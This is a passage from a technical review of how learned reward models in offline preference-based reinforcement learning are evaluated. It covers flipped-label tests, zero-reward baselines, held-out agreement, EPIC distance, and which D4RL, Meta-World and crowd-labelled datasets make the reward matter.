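- SARA, from Rajaram and colleagues, uses four hopper and walker2d datasets, two from Kitchen and two in which a simulated hand turns a pen. It reports the true reward and three levels of flipped labels.
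- *OPRIDE* (2026) uses ten Meta-World tasks and six AntMaze datasets, and reports a zero reward on the pushing task.
- *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation. It tests noisy labels, and compares fitted rewards with the true reward on two walking tasks.
- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports IQL with the true reward and with zero reward on each task.

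The list contains no run with fully shuffled labels. SARA's robustness test, which flips some of the labels, comes nearest. Flipping a fraction f of the labels reduces the average signal they give the reward model to 1 − 2f of its original size, because each wrong label cancels a right one. Flipping 40 per cent leaves a fifth of the signal. Flipping 50 per cent would leave none, so a run at that level would have served as a control.

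Without a zero-reward baseline, a score that barely changes when labels are flipped is ambiguous. On walker2d-medium-expert, SARA scored 108.4 with the original labels and 109.0 with 40 per cent flipped. DPPO, which trains the policy on predicted preferences without a reward model, went from 108.7 to 108.6. The methods could be robust to the errors, or they could be ignoring the labels, since a zero reward scores about 106 on this dataset. SARA's results on hopper-medium-replay are more persuasive. It scored 84.7 with the original labels, 82.9 with 20 per cent flipped and 65.8 with 40 per cent flipped, while a zero reward and cloning both score below 30. The labels must have mattered there, and SARA kept most of their value despite the errors.

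Preference Transformer's score on walker2d-medium-expert fell from 109.7 to 93.7 when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. A bad reward may still lower the score on a dataset where a good reward cannot raise it.

### Agreement on held-out comparisons

Researchers can also test the reward model before training a policy on it. The easiest way is to hold out some comparisons and count how often the model predicts the answer. Shin and colleagues did this after ten rounds of questions. Their results for Maze2D-medium appear below, beside the scores of the resulting policies. Each learner's scores are relative to its own result with the true reward.

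| Rule for choosing pairs | Held-out comparisons predicted, % | Score with AWR | Score with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 68.6 | 71.6 | 41.1 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 78.3 | 86.4 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 82.4 | 71.0 | 115.4 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 79.5 | 52.6 | 1.6 |
| Dropout, information gain | 75.6 | 44.4 | 34.5 |

With AWR, the reward model's accuracy is unrelated to the policy's score. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy. On Kitchen-complete, all five reward models predicted 98 or 99 per cent of the comparisons correctly, but the policies scored between 48.5 and 158.8. Those scores are unreliable, however, because Kitchen's returns are small.

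Held-out agreement has three limitations. It tests only the order of two segment totals, so it cannot detect a wrong offset or a reward that is flat within each segment. The test pairs come from the recordings, but the learned policy may spend its time in states that are rare there. Many pairs are also easy, so in a dataset full of falls, a model that can only distinguish a fall from a hop will predict most comparisons correctly but can't help choose between two good hops.

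Human labels also keep a reward model's measured accuracy below 100 per cent, because people make mistakes. Suppose every question has a right answer and two people err independently at the same rate q. They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals the 25 per cent disagreement rate that Rajaram and colleagues cite when q is about 0.15. At that error rate, a perfect reward model would match one person's answers about 85 per cent of the time.

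### Correlation with the true reward

Rajaram and colleagues repeated their step-by-step correlation between learned and true rewards at every level of flipped labels. The table shows Preference Transformer's correlations next to the scores of the policies trained on its rewards.

| Labels flipped | walker2d-medium-expert, correlation | walker2d-medium-expert, score | hopper-medium-replay, correlation | hopper-medium-replay, score |
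|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.04 | 74.5 |
| 10 per cent | 0.33 | 109.9 | 0.08 | 86.3 |
| 20 per cent | 0.11 | 109.4 | 0.03 | 49.8 |
| 40 per cent | −0.14 | 93.7 | −0.04 | 58.7 |

On walker2d-medium-expert, the correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.11 but the score does not change. The correlation shows a loss of information that the score does not, which is the purpose of a direct check.

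On hopper-medium-replay the correlation is near zero throughout, yet the policies score far above cloning's 26.7. The reward must have been useful in some way that a step-by-step correlation doesn't measure. The useful part may be its constant offset, which can be enough to keep a hopper upright but doesn't affect the correlation, because a correlation subtracts the average from both rewards.

Two rewards can also differ in timing. Suppose a route has three steps, and the true reward is 0, 0 and 1. A second reward adds a bonus for reaching better places and takes it back for leaving them, which gives 2, −1 and 0. Both add up to 1, but their correlation over the three steps is −0.19. If the bonuses depend only on where the robot is and there is no discounting, each route from start to goal has the same total under both rewards, so both favour the same route. This kind of change is called potential-based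 shaping, and a person's sense of progress could easily resemble it.

### Distances between reward functions

EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, is a distance that ignores shaping. It first puts each reward R into a standard form,

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where s′ is the next state and the average runs over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Any shaping bonus cancels in this sum. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

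This fixes the timing problem but leaves others. The average needs rewards for random combinations of state, action and next state, most of which are physically impossible, and a reward model trained on a few hundred clips gives unreliable rewards for them. Like the ordinary correlation, EPIC ignores the reward's scale and any constant added to it, but IQL's weights depend on the scale, and the constant matters when episodes can end early. EPIC also requires a reward that depends on a single step, so it does not apply directly to Preference Transformer or SARA, whose rewards depend on history. Both EPIC and the correlation need a true reward to compare against, which is unavailable when the target is people's preferences.

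### Human ratings of the learned behaviour

People can judge the finished policy instead, as Kim and colleagues did on AntMaze. Their 40 comparisons appear to come from five trajectories of each of eight training runs, so they are closer to eight independent comparisons than to 40. Even with 40 independent comparisons, one side would need to win at least 27 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

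A rating of the behaviour has the same weakness as a benchmark score, because a policy that closely imitates good recordings will be rated well whatever reward it was trained on. As with a score, the evaluator should compare the trained policy with one trained on shuffled labels or a zero reward, without knowing which is which. Kim and colleagues compared three learned rewards. This shows which was best but not how much any of them added. Skipping the pairs in which both robots failed equally also hides how often that happened.

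### Retraining with a different learner

A reward that captured the task should work for more than one learner. On Maze2D-medium, however, the ranking of two rewards reversed when the learner changed. The reward from ensemble disagreement scored 86.4 with AWR and 33.1 with CQL, while the reward from information gain scored 71.0 with AWR and 115.4 with CQL. Shin and colleagues suggest that the method of choosing questions interacts with the policy learner in complex ways. With three seeds, chance may explain part of the reversal. A ranking of reward models based on one learner may not hold for another.

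Success with a second learner is weak evidence for the learned reward if both learners stay close to the same good recordings. Failure is ambiguous too, since CQL may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. The harshest test trains an online learner from scratch on the learned reward in the simulator, with no recordings to constrain the policy. But Li and colleagues note that an online learner explores and so needs a reward that is right everywhere, while an offline learner needs one that ranks well-covered policies correctly. A reward model could therefore fail the online test and still be good enough for offline learning.

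### When the person wants something else

Of the checks above, only held-out comparisons and human ratings use the person's own judgement. The others compare the learned reward or the policy with the benchmark's reward. This is fair with a scripted teacher, but with human labels it is fair only if the person wanted what the benchmark rewards. Rajaram and colleagues defend the correlation by arguing that the labelling instructions for these tasks closely match the benchmark's reward. The instructions do match it, since they ask for distance and stability, but the human answers match it less well and often disagreed with the scripted ones.

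In one demonstration by Shin and colleagues, the supervisor wanted the ball to avoid a region in the middle of the medium maze. After 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer path around the region to reach the goal. The benchmark's reward rises as the ball nears the goal, so a detour tends to lower the score. A method that ignored the supervisor and went straight through would score higher on the benchmark, and its share earned would also be higher.

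The share can still be useful in such cases if the person who gave the labels also provides the score. They would compare the policy trained on their labels with one trained on shuffled labels, without knowing which was which. If the policy trained on their labels won only half of the comparisons, the labels would have contributed nothing.

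## Benchmarks on which the reward makes a difference

A zero-reward run can show that a dataset is a poor test of reward learning. Comparing reward models requires datasets on which training with a useless reward produces a bad policy. Shin and colleagues selected such datasets from D4RL and added their own tasks, and Choi and colleagues created new datasets for this purpose.

### What makes a dataset sensitive to the reward

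Suppose a robot stands at a junction where a left turn leads to its goal and a right turn leads to a dead end. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and 1,000 recordings start at the junction. With the true reward, a good learner always turns left. The table shows how often the robot reaches the goal when a learner such as IQL gets a zero reward, and so clones the recordings, and when a strongly pessimistic learner gets the negated reward.

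| Recordings | Zero reward, cloning, % | Negated reward, pessimistic learner, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 left turns | 100 | 100 |
| 900 left and 100 right, all equally long | 90 | 0 |
| 500 left and 500 right, all equally long | 50 | 0 |
| 500 left and 500 right, but the right-turn recordings break off early | 50 | 100 |

If the agent turns left in every recording, the reward makes no difference. If it turns left in nine out of ten, and left is correct, a good reward can improve IQL's score by only ten points. The recordings should therefore show varied behaviour, and the correct behaviour should not dominate.

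In the last row, IQL with a zero reward fails half the time, so a check with IQL alone would wrongly accept the dataset as one on which the reward makes a difference. But a pessimistic learner avoids the route that breaks off, and reaches the goal even when trained on a reward that penalises reaching it. To prevent this, episodes should have equal length, and there should be several ways of staying in the data for a whole episode, with different true returns.

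Data recorded for many tasks often meets these conditions without special design. In Maze2D, for example, only the reward indicates which of many goals is the target.

AntMaze also has many routes. But if its recordings mark the episode as over when the robot reaches the goal, a learned reward could teach the robot to get there just by being negative everywhere, because reaching the goal stops the penalties. AntMaze therefore needs the average-reward control as well as a zero-reward run.

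Training with the true reward must also produce a better policy than training without it. This requires a dataset with enough good behaviour to build on and a learner that can use it.

### Filtering D4RL

Tests built for reward learning existed before this problem came up in offline work. *DERAIL* (2020) is, as far as its developers know, the first suite of diagnostic environments for reward and imitation learning. Each task isolates one capability, which gives a more detailed picture of an algorithm's weaknesses than a score on a complex benchmark. The developers found that performance depended heavily on implementation details. But Shin and colleagues point out that existing suites of this kind let the learner act in the environment, so they do not test learning from fixed recordings.

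Shin and colleagues therefore filtered D4RL by degradation percentage. They set the threshold at 20 per cent to leave enough room for a learned reward to beat a trivial one, and they applied it only to their AWR runs. For the five datasets they kept, the table shows the degradation percentages for the other three learners, calculated with the same formula from Shin and colleagues' returns.

| Dataset | AWR, % | BCQ, % | BEAR, % | CQL, % |
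|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87 | 81 | 32 | 75 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86 | 74 | 0 | 71 |
| flow-merge-random | 58 | 94 | 0 | 37 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| kitchen-complete | 25 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Only the smallest maze passes with all four learners. Some of the zeros mean only that the learner also failed with the true reward, as BEAR did on the larger maze, flow-merge and halfcheetah-random, and BCQ did on halfcheetah-random.

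A percentage threshold therefore needs a second rule, that the true reward must lead to a good policy. With AWR, this rule would remove halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete and leave the two mazes and flow-merge. Choosing datasets by the size of a gap also favours those where the constant rewards did badly by chance. With three seeds and a threshold of 20 per cent, this could affect the borderline cases but is unlikely to affect the mazes.

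### Several preferences for the same recordings

Shin and colleagues introduced new tasks in which the preferred behavior differs from the recorded behavior. In the open maze, the recordings show a ball moving between random points on a five-by-three grid. From this one dataset, they taught the ball to circle counter-clockwise, circle clockwise, trace a digital 2, trace a Z and stay near the top. In the medium maze, they taught it to avoid a forbidden region on the way to the goal.

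Training on opposite preferences serves as a control, because a learner that ignored its reward would produce the same policy for clockwise and counter-clockwise circling and could satisfy at most one of the two preferences. The evidence for the maze shapes is mostly pictures of trajectories, but a third task has quantitative results.

CartPole is a simulated cart that moves left and right with a pole hinged on top. Shin and colleagues changed the rules so that every trajectory lasted 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track or the cart left the visible area. They recorded 1,000 random trajectories and trained three policies from comparisons, one to balance the pole and two to spin it like a windmill. They then counted how many of the 200 steps showed the wanted behaviour.

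| Behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced, cart in view | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Pole turning clockwise, cart in view | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Pole turning counter-clockwise, cart in view | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The counter-clockwise policy spends at most ten steps turning the other way, while the clockwise policy spends 128 steps doing so. Both policies learned from the same random recordings, so the preferences must have caused the difference.

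The two spinning tasks are mirror images, but one policy rotates the pole in the right direction for 190 steps and the other for 128, so the method evidently doesn't work equally well every time. The supervisor wanted the pole to spin as fast as possible, but the step count ignores speed, so a slow rotation in the right direction gets a full score. The balancing policy balances the pole for 111 of 200 steps, which is far better than the random recordings, but it doesn't keep the pole up throughout.

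The six participants in the medium-maze pilot study also taught the counter-clockwise orbit. Shin and colleagues report that all six succeeded and that their orbits were nearly identical to the one the researchers had taught. This result is more informative than the participants' medium-maze scores because none of the recordings contained an orbit to imitate.

### New recordings on Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite

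Choi and colleagues wanted tasks with a standard score, so they built datasets from eight Meta-World tasks and three from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that must walk, hop or balance. For each task, they trained three Soft Actor-Critic agents from scratch with the true reward and kept all the agents' experience. They stopped training when the agents succeeded about half the time or, on the control suite, which has no success rate, when the return was about half of its eventual level. Because they measured progress only every 50,000 steps, final success rates ranged from 32 per cent for sweeping to 78 per cent for pulling a lever.

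This "medium-replay" data contains early failures, half-learned attempts and some successes. They also built a "medium-expert" dataset for each of three Meta-World tasks, with 600 recordings apiece:

- 50 of an expert doing the task;
- 50 of an expert doing it with the object and goal in other positions;
- 100 of an expert doing a different task;
- 200 of a random policy;
- 200 of a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise.

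They added random noise to the actions of all these policies.

A scripted teacher compared segments of 25 steps, with a tie threshold of 12.5. Meta-World's reward runs from 0 to 10 per step, so the threshold is a tenth of the total reward for a segment that averages 5 per step. Choi and colleagues took the threshold from B-Pref, a benchmark for online preference learning.

Before comparing reward models, they trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with each of the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used. The table gives success rates in per cent for Meta-World and returns for the control suite, averaged over six seeds.

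| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button, replay | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Close box, replay | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turn dial, replay | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Sweep, replay | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Press button with a wall, replay | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Sweep into, replay | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| Open drawer, replay | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
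| Pull lever, replay | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Close box, expert mix | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Sweep, expert mix | 85.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Hammer, expert mix | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Hopper, hopping (return) | 158.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| Walker, walking (return) | 839.6 | 189.6 | 234.1 | 28.8 |
| Humanoid, walking (return) | 250.9 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 1.4 |

No dataset fails the check. "Sweep into" comes closest, with training on the true reward scoring just over three times as high as training on the best wrong one. Training on the negated reward never reaches 3 per cent on Meta-World, whereas on D4RL's hopper-medium it gave IQL its highest score.

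Whether the reward makes a difference on robot-arm tasks depends on how the data were collected. Li and colleagues recorded a controller that solves the Meta-World tasks and ended each recording on success. On these data, IQL did about as well with zero reward as with the true one. The reward does make a difference on Choi and colleagues' datasets, which mix in random behaviour and data from other tasks, or include the whole record of an agent learning from scratch.

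The way tasks are scored probably also widens the gaps. A halfcheetah that runs at half speed gets roughly half the score, but a gripper that completes half a movement scores zero. On D4RL's halfcheetah-medium-replay, which also comes from an agent in training and has episodes of equal length, training with zero reward lowered IQL's score by less than eight points.

The check covers only one learner, with one set of parameters that Choi and colleagues took from D4RL's locomotion tasks. ATAC, tuned for each wrong reward as in Li and colleagues' experiments, might score higher on the same recordings. But it would have less to learn from than on D4RL's hopper if all the episodes have Meta-World's usual length of 500 steps.

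### How existing methods did on the new recordings

The next table shows success rates with 500 scripted labels. The average covers all eight medium-replay tasks from Meta-World. SeqRank, a predecessor of LiRE, compares each new segment with an earlier one and so builds only short rankings.

| Method | Average of eight | Press button | Button with a wall | Sweep into | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
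| Zero reward | 10.3 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| DPPO | 15.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Inverse preference learning | 23.8 | 34.7 | 8.9 | 32.2 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary reward model | 40.4 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 98.1 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 | 22.9 | 0.9 | 20.5 | 88.7 |
| OPRL | 42.5 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 94.1 |
| SeqRank | 50.3 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 99.5 |
| LiRE | 74.8 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 49.1 | 99.4 |
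| True reward | 86.1 | 88.3 | 56.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |

On average, the ordinary reward model closes 40% of the performance gap between zero reward and the true reward, and LiRE closes 85%. On three of the tasks (the two buttons and "sweep into"), the ordinary model does no better than zero reward, so its 500 labels did not improve performance. Preference Transformer, which nearly matched the true reward on D4RL locomotion, performs about as well as the ordinary model here.

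The drawer-opening task easily passes the wrong-reward check, but four of the methods score between 94 and 100 on it. A dataset can be sensitive to the reward and still be so easy that good and mediocre reward models get similar scores.

On the button task with a wall, LiRE's policy succeeds more often than the one trained on the true reward, even with only 100 labels. The success rate from training on the true reward is therefore not an upper bound on this task.

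Some of the low scores come from how Choi and colleagues trained the reward models. The ordinary model's average rises from 40.4 to 56.7 with 5,000 training passes over the labels instead of 300. They ran DPPO and inverse preference learning with the settings from those methods' official code, and a group proposing its own method has less reason to tune the others. The table is better evidence that 500 labels often fail than of how much the methods differ.

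The ranking of methods also changes with the dataset. On the expert mix, DPPO was best at closing the box with 500 labels, succeeding in 41.0 per cent of attempts against 25.3 for LiRE. On the hammer task, LiRE succeeded in 50.2 per cent of attempts, and no other method exceeded 8 per cent. On the control suite, LiRE's return on the walker task was 822, almost equal to that of the true reward, but its return on the humanoid task was 104, closer to the 60 obtained with a zero reward than to the 251 obtained with the true one.

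In 2025, Gao and colleagues used these recordings for their weighting method, whereas Rajaram and colleagues still tested SARA on D4RL.

### Crowd labels for thirty tasks

Yuan and colleagues addressed a different weakness of preference benchmarks, the reliance on scripted teachers. Their platform provides crowd labels for about 15 million steps across 30 tasks, including robot locomotion, mazes, Atari games and simulated driving.

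They tested their quality control on a left turn in the driving simulator. Experts labelled 300 segments, and five workers labelled 100 each under three conditions. In the first, workers read only the task description. The second added five examples with an expert's analysis, and the third added the platform's accuracy filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage, reaching 98 per cent in the third. This figure covers one task and measures how well the labels match the experts' judgement, not whether the offline learner needs them.

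The table shows IQL's scores on six of the D4RL datasets.

| Dataset | True reward | Scripted labels, feed-forward | Crowd labels, feed-forward | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.7 | 109.8 | 109.4 | 109.1 |
| door-expert | 106.7 | 105.4 | 105.7 | 105.0 |
| door-cloned | 3.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| pen-cloned | 83.4 | 59.9 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 97.4 | 70.1 | 87.1 | 22.7 |
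| walker2d-medium-replay | 82.2 | 68.6 | 67.3 | 56.5 |

Li and colleagues' zero-reward run scored 106.2 on walker2d-medium-expert. The recordings already determine the result on this dataset, so even careful human labels cannot make it informative. The door-expert scores look the same, and IQL fails with every reward on door-cloned. The medium-replay datasets are more useful. Cloning scores 26.7 and 19.3 on them, so the crowd labels evidently helped the feed-forward model, and the transformer's 22.7 on the hopper is a real failure.

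With IQL and scripted labels, the two architectures differ by less than four points on average in each task group (locomotion, AntMaze and the robot hand). But with CQL on AntMaze, the transformer leads by 45.6 to 29.3, even with scripted labels.

On door-expert, CQL scored −0.3 with the true reward and between 102.6 and 103.9 with each of the four learned rewards. Scripted and crowd labels gave similar scores with both architectures, so the preference labels probably don't explain the gain. More likely, CQL fails with the true reward for a technical reason, such as the reward's scale, and any reward of moderate size lets it copy the expert.

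Yuan and colleagues used medium-quality recordings for the Atari games because expert data "only requires good imitation performance without reward function learning", but they still included expert recordings for the robot hand. Crowd labels gave higher scores than scripted labels on all five Atari games, but the lead was clearly larger than the spread between runs only in Breakout, where crowd labels gave 33.5, scripted labels 3.0 and the true reward 79.9.

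Their driving results have a similar gap, because plain imitation might have done as well and there is no comparison with a useless reward to rule this out. Each dataset combined 800 trajectories from an agent that succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time with 200 from an expert that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, so between 51 and 84 per cent of all the trajectories succeed. IQL's success rates, averaged over three driving tasks, were 70 per cent with a hand-designed reward, 63 with scripted labels and 71 with crowd labels.

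In another experiment, people compared clips of a walking robot separately for speed, stride length, torso height and two other attributes. A user could then ask the trained policy for a faster or taller walk, and the robot changed its gait to match. As with the opposite orbits, one dataset produced different behaviours. But the policy received the requested attributes as an input, so it could have imitated the matching recordings while making little use of the reward.

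### Whether real robot logs look like this

Datasets chosen because the reward matters may differ from the recordings robotics groups keep. People usually save demonstrations by competent operators, delete the failures and stop recording when the task is done. Li and colleagues' Meta-World data resembles these recordings, and on it the true reward added almost nothing.

The new recordings are artificial. Two-thirds of each expert mix comes from a random or half-random policy, and few people would run an expensive arm at random for hundreds of episodes. Collecting the replay data requires training an agent by trial and error with the true reward, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. LiRE's 34-point lead over the ordinary reward model therefore can't be used to predict its gain on a real log.

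Benchmarks on which the reward makes a difference allow a fair comparison of reward models, because a reward model can fail on them. When the dataset is a clean set of demonstrations of the desired task, cloning them is more practical and saves the cost of preference labels.

Preference labels are most useful when the person wants something other than what the recordings were made for, which Shin and colleagues consider the usual situation. Curated recordings can test this too if the experimenter changes the request, for example by asking a delivery robot to keep out of a corridor it used to cross. The recordings must include another route, because otherwise even a correct reward can't produce a detour, and a low score would reflect the missing data.

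Few experiments so far have combined human preference labels with datasets on which the reward makes a difference. For the Meta-World tasks, Choi and colleagues used human labels from a single researcher on one button-pressing dataset. Collecting crowd labels for all eight replay datasets, and comparing the results with a zero-reward run, would test both the labels and the reward models.
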